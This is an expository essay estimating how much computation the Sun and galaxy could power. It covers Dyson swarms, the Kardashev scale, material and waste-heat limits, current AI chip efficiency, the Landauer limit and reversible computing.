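# How Much Computation Space Could Support, and What That Means for the Expansion of AI

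## The argument and the terms it uses

How much computation a civilisation can run depends on how much energy it can supply to its computers and how much computation they do per unit of energy. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly twenty trillion times the power humanity uses, and almost all of it misses the planets and escapes into interstellar space. Since at least 1960, physicists and astronomers have asked what a technological civilisation might do with this energy. By the late 1990s some writers had proposed computing as the best use, and AI's growing demand for computing power has since given companies a reason to take an interest. In January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX applied to launch up to one million satellites that would run computers in orbit. The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), quoted SpaceX's description of the project as the first step towards "becoming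 a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can harness the full power of its star.

### One multiplication

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which something supplies or uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electrical energy in 2024. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, that is an average power of 47 billion watts, or about a quarter of one per cent of the 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses for everything.

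Computation also needs a unit. Writers on this subject count operations, the elementary steps of a computer, but they define an operation differently. Some count each change to a single bit. Others count FLOPs, the usual unit for AI, where each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A FLOP takes many bit operations, so figures in the two units can't be compared directly.

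Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, which also supplies the energy figures above, puts the calculation in one line:

C = f × P × η

Here P is the power a civilisation commands, f is the fraction of it that goes to computing, and η (eta) is the number of operations its computers perform per joule. Their product, C, is measured in operations per second. Sharma sets η at 10¹² FLOP per joule, a figure for AI hardware in 2026 that allows for losses to memory, networks and cooling. Manufacturers' peak figures for current AI chips are about four to forty times higher.

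If P is the Sun's whole output and all of it goes to computing, C is 3.8 × 10³⁸ FLOP per second. Sharma estimates the world's AI computing in 2024 at between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 11 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The Sun could therefore power between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁷ times as much AI computing as humanity ran that year, with chips no better than today's. Using the galaxy's output, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts, would multiply that by a hundred billion.

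### Why rough numbers are good enough here

This is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies a few approximate quantities to get an answer good to a factor of ten or so. The physicist Enrico Fermi, as Conrad (2017), in *Physics Puzzler*, tells it, would ask his introductory students how many piano tuners there are in Chicago and let them use no books. AAMT's *Piano tuners*, a page from an Australian association of mathematics teachers, works through one answer. Three million people in families of four make 750,000 families. If one family in five owns a piano, the city has 150,000 pianos. A tuner who services four a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year, gets through 1,000. If each piano needs one tuning a year, Chicago has work for about 150 tuners. The true number may differ by a factor of two or three, but nobody should expect 15 tuners or 1,500. (The Fermi paradox, the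 puzzle of why the sky shows no sign of other civilisations, shares only the physicist's name with the Fermi estimate.)

An error of a factor of three, which might matter a good deal to a piano company, does not matter for the comparison between the Sun and the world's data centres. Suppose that four inputs to the solar estimate each carry a typical error of a factor of ten (an order of magnitude). If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the estimate will typically be off by a factor of about a hundred. If they all inflate the estimate, it is ten thousand times too large. Dividing the lower of the two ratios above by ten thousand still leaves enough solar power for about three trillion times the AI computing of 2024.

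The argument tolerates rough estimates only where the margin is that wide. Running a computer in orbit and running the same computer on the ground have similar costs, so an error of a factor of two could change which is cheaper. A wide margin also doesn't help if a step in the reasoning is false. If nobody can ever build the collectors, for example, the surplus of sunlight makes no difference, so each step needs to be stated separately.

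### The five premises

The argument that AI or some other technology will expand into space and turn what it finds there into computation runs as follows.

1. Space holds far more energy and matter than humanity uses.
2. Computers can turn that energy and matter into computation at some attainable efficiency.
3. Someone can build the machinery to do it.
4. That machinery can reach the resources.
5. Some agent (a state, a company, an AI system) will want the resources and will be able to take them.

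Premises 1 to 4 are claims about physics and engineering. Together they imply that a vast amount of computation is possible, but a reader can accept them without believing that anyone will ever act on them. The prediction that someone *will* act also needs premise 5, which combines two claims, that an agent will want the Sun's whole output and that nothing will prevent the agent from using it. Rivals or laws could stop an agent that wants this much power, and an agent that faces no such obstacles might have no use for it. Sharma accepts the arithmetic but treats everything beyond the use of one planet's sunlight as a thought experiment.

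Freeman Dyson, the physicist known for the idea of surrounding a star with solar collectors, drew much the same line. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, quotes a 1966 essay in which Dyson declined to discuss motives and offered only "an existence proof for certain technological possibilities". Dyson reasoned that if crude methods would do the job, the conclusion stands whatever better methods turn up later. He also offered a rule of thumb about behaviour: however big or crazy a physically possible project is, one technological society in a million might feel driven to attempt it. That is enough for an astronomer who surveys many stars and needs only one to show something odd, but it is very weak support for a forecast about one civilisation or one AI. Applying premise 5 to our own case requires a separate argument, based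 on what particular agents want and what would stop them.

### The Dyson swarm, the Kardashev scale and the history of the idea

According to *Dyson Spheres*, a review by Wright (2020), Dyson credited the original idea to *Star Maker*, a 1937 novel by Olaf Stapledon. He published the scientific version in June 1960 in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a one-page report in *Science* that proposed a search for stars that look dark to the eye but glow in the infrared. A star would look like this if a civilisation used most of its light, because the civilisation would have to get rid of the same amount of energy as heat. Dyson wrote, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system".

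Dyson used the solar system as his worked example. Jupiter, with a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ grams, would make a shell two to three metres thick around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance. Taking Jupiter apart would need about as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Industry growing at 1 per cent a year would expand a trillionfold in some 3,000 years, a short time next to the life of a star. Dyson thought that, barring accidents, population pressure would eventually drive an intelligent species to build something like this shell. The 1960 paper therefore contained a version of premise 5, which he dropped six years later. He called the sphere "a little joke" in a 2008 interview, which Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) recalls.

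Some readers took the shell to be solid. Dyson replied in a letter the same year that a solid shell was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits. Wright explains that a star exerts no net pull on a perfect shell around it, so nothing holds the shell in place, and without constant correction a small push would make it drift until it struck the star. A Dyson swarm avoids this problem because it consists of separate solar collectors, each on its own orbit, which together catch much of the star's light. *Ground to Dust* (2025), a study of collisions in such swarms, describes the number of collectors as literally astronomical, whatever their size. The solar panels now orbiting the Earth are a tiny start on such a swarm. By Wright's rough figure, they cover about a tenth of a square kilometre, enough to block one part in 10¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

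Dyson's growth figure also shows why later writers care so much about self-replicating machinery, automated industry that can build copies of itself from raw materials and energy. A trillionfold expansion takes forty doublings. At 1 per cent a year, each doubling takes about seventy years, which gives Dyson's three millennia. Machinery that doubled every year would achieve the same expansion in forty years. Premise 3 therefore depends largely on how short the doubling time can be and on what would stop the doubling early.

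In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who apparently also coined the term "Dyson sphere", sorted civilisations by power. Type I was humanity's level at the time, Type II had the power output of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. *Ground to Dust* points out that Kardashev was measuring the power a civilisation put into a broadcast, though the scale is now used more loosely. The astronomer Carl Sagan later raised Type I to 10¹⁶ watts, which Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) describes as "very roughly" the sunlight falling on the Earth, and made each type ten billion times the last. His continuous index is K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, with P in watts. Humanity uses 2 × 10¹³ watts, so K is about 0.73. Because the scale is logarithmic, reaching Type I would take 500 times as much power. The Sun's full output is about forty billion times the Type I level.

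Robert Bradbury applied these ideas to computers in the 1990s. In a July 1999 mailing-list message, *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury, 1999), he announced the name "Matrioshka Brain", after the nested Russian dolls, for a set of computing layers around a star in which each layer runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Bradbury thought a single layer might use about 30 per cent of the star's energy, and the nested version 80 to 90 per cent. Wright later worked through the thermodynamics and found that nesting brings little or no advantage for computing, though the proposal to power a computer with a star does not depend on it.

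The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the calculation from one star to all reachable stars. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* concerned what humanity loses by delay. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* estimated how much computation the "cosmic endowment" could support, meaning all the matter and energy in the part of the universe that probes launched from Earth could still reach. The book uses round numbers: up to about 10²⁰ reachable stars, 10⁴⁷ operations per second from each, and 10¹⁸ seconds of steady starlight. Multiplied together, they give 10⁸⁵ operations. *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to the book, restates this as the equivalent of 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. Bostrom offered the estimate as a lower bound.

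The lower bound holds only for a civilisation with far better computers than ours, as the figures for a single star show. Sharma gets 3.8 × 10³⁸ FLOP per second from the Sun. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, a short encyclopedia entry whose reasoning is labelled "extreme handwaving" in the text, gives 10⁴² operations per second for a typical star, and Bostrom gives 10⁴⁷. The highest figure is more than eight orders of magnitude above the lowest. Almost all of that gap comes from the efficiency η and the choice of what to count as an operation, rather than from the amount of starlight. Sharma assumes chips of the kind now on sale and counts FLOPs. Bostrom assumes molecular machinery working close to the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must produce, and counts much smaller steps. Estimates of the number of lives are even less certain, because they also require a guess at how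 much computing one human mind needs. Bostrom used 10¹⁸ operations per second; Sharma uses 10¹⁶ and allows a factor of ten either way.

### Four meanings of "available"

Dyson expected readers to ask in what sense the mass of Jupiter is accessible. The same question applies to every resource estimate in this subject, because "available" can mean at least four things. A resource may merely exist. It is usable if some known process would turn it into power or machinery, and reachable if equipment could get to it in the time allowed. It is worth acquiring if whoever gets it ends up better off than if they had spent the effort elsewhere. Dyson's three answers, about growth, energy and the thickness of the shell, address the second meaning and part of the third. They do not address the fourth, which depends on what an agent wants and what its alternatives are, and so belongs with premise 5.

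Mining shows how much the first meaning and the last can differ. In *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (2013), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis defines ore as material that someone can extract at a profit, so a high concentration of metal is not enough. He excluded the main asteroid belt as too hard to reach and looked at asteroids that pass near the Earth, about 20,000 of which are more than 100 metres across. The companion paper *How Many Assay Probes to Find One Ore-bearing Asteroid?* (2013) lists the four probabilities he multiplied together: that current rockets can reach the asteroid, that it is of a promising type, that the engineering is feasible, and that the asteroid is rich in the material sought. For platinum and related metals, about one asteroid in 2,000 meets all four conditions, which leaves roughly ten of the 20,000. For water, the figure is one in 1,100.

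That is also a Fermi estimate, and it shrinks the supply by more than three orders of magnitude even before considering the price of platinum. The Sun's surplus could absorb a cut that large many times over, but a company planning to mine asteroids could not. The last of the four meanings also shifts with circumstances in a way that the others mostly do not. Geologists distinguish resources from reserves, and USGS's *Maybe mineable terms describe mineral resources and reserves* defines reserves to include only what miners can recover economically "under current market conditions", so a rise in price can enlarge the reserves without any change in the rock. An industry that built its own machines out of asteroids would face very different costs from a mining firm in 2013 that had to launch everything from the ground, so today's prices are a poor guide to what would be worth mining then.

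## Energy, matter and heat in the solar system

Premise 1 is the easiest of the five to check, because astronomers have measured most of what it depends on. The relevant factors are energy, matter and heat. Heat matters because a computer turns practically all the power it draws into heat, and hardware that can't shed it fast enough will fail.

### Energy

IAU (2015), the International Astronomical Union's resolution on standard values for the Sun and planets, gives the Sun's output as 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts and the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance as 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth blocks sunlight over a disc of area π × (6.37 × 10⁶ m)², or 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres. It therefore receives 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

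Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 × 10¹⁸ joules a year, an average of 20 trillion watts. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17 per cent in a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 billion watts. The agency projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, an average of about 108 billion watts.

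| | Average power (watts) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | |
| All human energy use | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 360 |
| Sunlight meeting the Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 8,700 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.83 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 billion |

Multiplying the three ratios shows that the Sun emits 7 × 10¹⁵ times as much power as data centres use. The comparison is slightly inconsistent because the data-centre figure measures electricity, while the world figure includes the energy in fuel before power stations turn it into electricity. Correcting for this would change one ratio by a factor of two or three.

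Sunlight also provides far more energy than the alternatives. Earth's largest store of fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that a fusion reactor could burn. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. That would last 25 billion years at humanity's current rate of energy use, but the Sun emits the same amount in eleven and a half hours.

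### Matter

NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet* lists the masses of possible sources of raw material. The Moon has a mass of 7.3 × 10²² kilograms, Mercury 3.3 × 10²³, the Earth 6.0 × 10²⁴ and Jupiter 1.9 × 10²⁷. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) gives 3 × 10²³ kilograms as about 150 times the mass of the main asteroid belt, which makes the belt about 2 × 10²¹ kilograms, or 3 per cent of the Moon's mass. Jupiter outweighs all the other planets together, but it consists almost entirely of hydrogen and helium, which are no use for mirrors or chips. Dyson counted all of that gas as building material for his shell.

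The mass a swarm needs depends mainly on how thin its collectors can be. Collectors that weigh μ kilograms per square metre and cover a whole sphere of radius R have a total mass of 4πR²μ. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate μ for collectors made from Mercury and placed at its distance from the Sun, 5.79 × 10¹⁰ metres. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. If half the planet's mass can become reflecting surface, as they assume, the collectors could weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

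They call that "ample", and expect the real design to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over a network of struts. A square metre of iron film that thin weighs 8 grams. Covering the whole sphere would take 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms of it, a thousandth of the mass of Mercury, or about a third of that of Ceres, the largest asteroid. The struts and the heat engines or solar cells on which the mirrors focus light would add to this. Even so, using a film instead of a sheet cuts the mass of the reflectors by a factor of 500, a far larger change than any remaining uncertainty about the Sun's output or Mercury's mass could make.

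Collectors on independent orbits also sometimes shade one another. Wright models random orbits, for which the fraction of sunlight caught is 1 − e^(−τ), where τ is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at their distance. Collectors with the same area as the sphere catch 63 per cent of the light, and three times that area catches 95 per cent. A small swarm loses little light to shading and is best placed close to the Sun, because a square metre at Mercury's distance receives 9,100 watts, nearly seven times as much as one at the Earth's.

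A swarm needs the right kinds of matter as well as enough of it. Mirrors can be made of iron or aluminium, which are both common, while solar cells need silicon. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, designed a swarm that uses 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. It would orbit 2.13 times as far from the Sun as the Earth does and turn 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity. According to the trade outlet pv magazine, the cells would cover 22 per cent of the sphere at that distance. That is 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, so each square metre would carry 0.46 kilograms of silicon, a layer 0.2 millimetres thick. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, Mercury is 30 per cent silicate. Between a fifth and a quarter of silicate rock is silicon, so Mercury's silicate contains about 2 × 10²² kilograms of it, around a sixth of what Peters's partial swarm would need.

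Computers need scarcer elements than collectors do. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, lists about a kilogram of copper in a standard data-centre server, as well as tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. If each server draws a kilowatt, servers using the Sun's whole output would need 3.8 × 10²³ kilograms of copper, more than the mass of Mercury. If copper makes up one part in ten thousand of the planet, roughly its share in primitive meteorites, Mercury could supply enough for only 3 × 10²² watts of servers. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, but 600 billion times the power of today's data centres.

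This limit looks easier to escape than the others because another metal could replace most of the copper. *Expert Assessment* lists copper's uses as wiring, circuit boards and heat sinks. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) likewise attributes nearly all the metal depletion from AI graphics cards to parts other than the processor and memory, chiefly the heat sink and the circuit board. Aluminium conducts heat and electricity well and is far more plentiful in rock than copper. A builder who needed trillions of servers would presumably redesign them to use aluminium. The rarer metals would also need substitutes, and nobody has shown that good ones exist for all of them.

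### Heat

The electricity that enters a computer switches transistors and pushes charge along wires, and it becomes heat almost at once. Storing the energy would only briefly delay the need to get rid of it. If Armstrong and Sandberg's half-millimetre of iron absorbed 9,100 watts per square metre and could not radiate, it would warm by about five degrees a second and melt within minutes. Wright therefore treats any long-lived swarm as being in a steady state, emitting exactly as much power as it absorbs. A swarm could beam some of this power away as radio waves or laser light, but it has to radiate all the power it uses for computing as heat.

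The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate at which a warm surface radiates:

P = A × σ × T⁴

P is the power in watts, A the area in square metres and T the temperature in kelvins (water freezes at 273 K). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and the formula is exact for a perfectly black surface. Because P depends on the fourth power of T, doubling the temperature lets the same radiator emit sixteen times as much heat.

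A complete shell at Mercury's orbit would absorb 9,100 watts per square metre on its inner face. It would have to radiate the same amount from its outer face, since heat radiated inward lands on another part of the shell. Setting σT⁴ equal to 9,100 gives a temperature of about 630 K, or 360 °C, and ordinary silicon chips fail well below that. A lone panel at the same distance would radiate from both faces and settle near 530 K. Cooling fins don't help a complete shell, because neighbouring fins absorb one another's radiation.

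At 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, a shell around the Sun radiates 460 watts per square metre. To radiate the Sun's whole output, it needs an area of 8.3 × 10²³ square metres, which means a radius of 2.6 × 10¹¹ metres, or 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) gives the same distance, and places a 30 K shell a hundred times further out.

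Cooling the shell from 630 K to 300 K multiplies its area and mass by twenty. The next table gives the mass of a complete sphere for several thicknesses at both distances. The figure in the last row comes from Wright, who finds that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would need roughly the mass of the Earth.

| Shell material | Kilograms per square metre | Mass at Mercury's orbit, 630 K (kg) | Mass at 1.7 times the Earth's distance, 300 K (kg) |
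|---|---|---|---|
| Iron film, 0.001 mm | 0.008 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| Silicon cells as in Peters | 0.46 | 1.9 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Half of Mercury, if spread at Mercury's orbit | 3.9 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Shell one centimetre thick | 21 | 9 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

Mercury holds just about enough silicon to cover a sphere at its own orbit with cells of that thickness, but silicon cells work badly at the temperatures there. Peters found that only a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would keep the cells cool enough and also let life on Earth persist, which helps explain the choice of distance. Even the partial sphere would warm the Earth by a little under 3 K.

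Using more energy could reduce the amount of matter needed for radiators. A refrigerator could keep the computers at 300 K while the radiators ran at 630 K. Thermodynamics requires at least 1.1 joules of work to move each joule of heat between those temperatures, so at most 47 per cent of the electricity would be left for the computers. Losing a little over half the power to save 95 per cent of the radiator could be worthwhile for a builder who was short of metal.

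An ideal computer would do more computation per joule in a larger shell colder than 300 K, because the Landauer limit falls with temperature. But Wright finds that for a large sphere working at that limit, doubling the mass increases the rate of computation by only about 20 per cent.

### How much heat the Earth can take

The same law applies to the Earth, which can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Burning fuel or splitting atoms on the ground adds heat that sunlight did not bring, and the planet has to warm until it radiates the extra. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a simple approximation for the warming:

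ΔT / T₀ ≈ Q / [(1 − A) × S]

Here T₀ is the present average surface temperature, about 288 K; Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface; S is the incoming sunlight, 1,361 watts per square metre; and A is the fraction of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3. One degree of warming corresponds to a Q of 3.3 watts per square metre, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. This is about 85 times the power humanity uses now and 1 per cent of the sunlight the planet receives.

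Balbi and Lingam tested the formula, which leaves out climate feedbacks, against a detailed simulation. For 1.2 watts per square metre, a level projected for the industrial regions of the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gives 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54. Scaling up the simulation's result gives 1.1 to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ watts for one degree of warming. A ceiling of 1 to 2 × 10¹⁵ watts is therefore a fair estimate for keeping this source of warming to about one degree.

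Present waste heat is far below that. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases humanity has added. Data centres produce about a four-hundredth of that waste heat, and could grow some 20,000-fold before their heat alone warmed the planet by a degree. At 2025's growth rate of 17 per cent a year, they would take sixty to seventy years to reach the ceiling. Zhu and Zhu (2026) therefore seem premature in arguing, in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, that thermodynamics, rather than data or capital, will be the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades.

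Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy demand grew by 15 per cent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would gain from a move into space.) Their calculation applies AI's growth rate to all human energy use from the start, although AI accounted for only 1.5 per cent of electricity in 2024. If it started from the 55 billion watts used by data centres, reaching the boiling point at the same growth rate would take a little over a century. This correction doesn't change their broader point, because under steady exponential growth even a hundredfold error in the starting figure shifts the date by only a few decades. The calculation does not show whether such growth could last that long.

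Solar power on the ground makes the limit less strict. Zhu and Zhu call it thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that the Sun was already delivering. Balbi and Lingam note, however, that panels are usually darker than what they cover, so the Earth absorbs sunlight it used to reflect. If a panel reflects 10 per cent of the light and converts 20 per cent into electricity, on ground that used to reflect 30 per cent, the extra light absorbed equals the electricity produced. Each joule of electricity then adds one joule of heat, compared with about three from a nuclear plant, which converts about a third of its heat into electricity. Panels over dark ground or ocean can avoid adding heat, but they still need a lot of area. At about 35 watts of electricity per square metre, averaged over night and cloud, producing 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts would require covering about a third of the world's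 land with panels.

The Earth's heat balance would therefore allow ten thousand times today's computing, but not a million times unless computers became much more efficient. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) concludes more generally that direct heating may push a growing civilisation to spread into space to lose its heat. Such a civilisation would then have a reason to leave the Earth even if it had enough fuel.

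### Which limit comes first

None of these limits currently constrains growth. The IEA attributes the bottlenecks to grid connections, chip manufacturing and a shortage of fast memory. If growth continued on Earth, the first physical limit would be waste heat, or land if the power were solar, at around 10¹⁵ watts.

Between 10¹⁵ and about 10²² watts, computation in space would not run short of anything on the list. Soon after that, building today's servers would use up Mercury's copper, and builders would have to change the design or take apart a larger body. Redesigned hardware could go further, until heat and matter together limited it. A complete shell at 300 K, with the same mass per square metre as Armstrong and Sandberg's, would need ten times the mass of Mercury, which is more than Mercury, Mars and the Moon combined. A thin-film shell would need less than a tenth of the Moon's mass.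 But a film that only reflects light is much simpler than a surface that also computes and spreads its heat evenly. The minimum mass per square metre of such a surface is the least certain number in the inventory.

The Sun's output is the last limit a growing civilisation would reach. Thinner materials, more common metals and hotter radiators can all raise the other limits, but better collectors cannot increase the Sun's output. A civilisation that used all of the Sun's light would have to get any further energy from other stars.

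## From sunlight to operations per second

In the formula C = f × P × η, the Sun determines P, while the efficiency η depends on the hardware. Two natural values for η are the efficiency of current chips and the efficiency of an ideal machine working at the Landauer limit.

### With the chips of 2026

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes figures for a 100-megawatt site built from its Vera Rubin systems, which entered production in 2026. The site holds 40,000 GPUs, the processors that do the AI arithmetic. That is 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of everything else on the site. Peak performance depends on how many bits the chips use to represent each number.

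| Number format | FLOP per second, whole site | FLOP per joule | FLOP per second, using the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 6 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10³⁹ |
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 5.4 × 10³⁹ |

The world's installed hardware is about as efficient as the hardware in the first row. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), all AI chips together had the computing power of more than 15 million NVIDIA H100 processors in January 2026 and needed over 10 billion watts. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit format, so the chips together perform about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

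These are peak figures, and chips fall short of them when waiting for data. Moving data also takes far more energy than arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts one 16-bit operation at about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules and reading one bit from main memory at about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. A chip is therefore efficient only if it uses each number many times before fetching the next. Sharma's rounder figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule allows for such losses.

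Estimates based on current hardware go out of date quickly. The student paper *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017) calculated that a computer powered by the Sun could do 9 × 10¹⁸ times as much as the fastest supercomputer of the day, or about 10³⁶ FLOP per second. With hardware from nine years later, the figure is several hundred times higher, partly because AI chips use shorter numbers than supercomputers do. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years while power consumption took 15 years to double, which implies that performance per watt doubled about every 1.6 years. They kept the number format fixed because they think it implausible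 that chipmakers can keep shortening numbers for much longer.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. The laws of physics, at the smallest scale, never turn two different states into the same state. Resetting a memory cell to 0 seems to do exactly that, because the cell could have held 0 or 1 beforehand and can only hold 0 afterwards. The difference between the two histories has to survive somewhere, and it passes into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, where nobody can recover it. In thermodynamic terms, the entropy of the cell (a measure of how many states it might be in) falls by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. If the surroundings are at temperature T, that means giving them at least this much heat:

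E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A chip that keeps the output and discards the inputs loses the information about which pair it was. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) cites several laboratory tests of Landauer's principle. In one of them, published in *Nature* in 2012, physicists used the position of a microscopic bead in a laser trap as a one-bit memory and found that the heat released approached kT ln 2 as they erased the bit more slowly.

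Dividing the Sun's output by 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures per second. Wright makes two corrections to this figure. A machine that sheds its heat at 300 K can turn at most 95 per cent of sunlight into useful work, which lowers the figure. Thermal radiation also carries away a third more entropy than the simple formula includes, which raises it. Together the corrections raise the maximum to 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second.

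### Bits and FLOPs

The ratio of 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ to 6 × 10³⁸, about two hundred million, overstates how much more efficient computers could become, because the larger number counts bit operations and the smaller one counts sums and multiplications. In *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, Scharf and Witkowski (2023) allow roughly 32², or about a thousand, bit operations for each FLOP on 32-bit numbers. Squaring makes sense because long multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Scharf and Witkowski conclude that the Sun could power at most 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second at the Landauer limit.

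By the same rule, a 16-bit FLOP takes 256 bit operations, an 8-bit FLOP takes 64 and a 4-bit FLOP takes 16. This converts the three results in the table above to 1.6, 1.7 and 0.9 × 10⁴¹ bit operations per second. Shorter numbers no longer appear to give a gain, and current chips are a factor of about a million from the Landauer limit.

If hardware improved by 40 per cent a year, it would close that gap in about forty years. *Canine mechanics and banking*, a blog post, extrapolates earlier trends to put computers at the limit around 2048. Such projections show only how long the trend would have to last. In the chips that *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* describes, switching one logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 35,000 times the Landauer limit, and sending a bit across the chip takes 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Designers would have to reduce the energy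 used by the wires as well as the gates, probably with something other than today's transistors.

### Colder computers

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, points out that a computer at 10 K could erase thirty times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. A refrigerator can't provide this gain. To move one joule of heat from hardware at temperature T to surroundings at 300 K, even an ideal refrigerator uses (300 − T)/T joules of work. Adding that work brings the total energy per erased bit back to what it would have been at 300 K.

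The computer therefore has to be somewhere already cold. By Garrett's figures, an object warmed only by the Sun settles at 28 K at 100 times the Earth's distance, and at 12 K at 550 times. But a radiator at 10 K needs 810,000 (30⁴) times the area of one at 300 K to shed the same heat. To shed the Sun's whole output at 10 K, even a radiator made of iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would have nearly three times the mass of Jupiter. Garrett proposes swarms that use only a small fraction of a star's light, and argues that a civilisation short of energy rather than material would prefer them to hot, compact ones.

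*The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a forum post, goes further and applies the Landauer limit at 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. That gives 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ bits per second. No real machine could achieve this rate, because a radiator at the same temperature as the background would absorb as much heat as it gave off. (The background itself is cooling, so a civilisation that waited could gain more.)

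### Reversible computation

A computer that never erased anything would not be subject to Landauer's limit. According to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that the only unavoidable energy use is then in setting up the input and writing the output.

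Single gates can also work this way. The Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and passes those two through unchanged. Applying it a second time restores the original bits, so it loses no information.

Reversible circuits need more hardware than ordinary ones. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing them, lists extra lines to hold spare bits, leftover outputs, and additional steps to undo the intermediate results. The circuits also have to run slowly, because moving electric charge quickly wastes energy. In the type of circuit that *RENESIS* covers, the energy used per operation is roughly proportional to speed, so running ten times slower cuts it about tenfold. A fixed power supply could then support ten times as many operations per second. But each device would run at a tenth of the speed, so the builder would need a hundred times as many devices. A thousandfold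 gain would take a million times as many, so the supply of matter would become the limit instead of the supply of energy.

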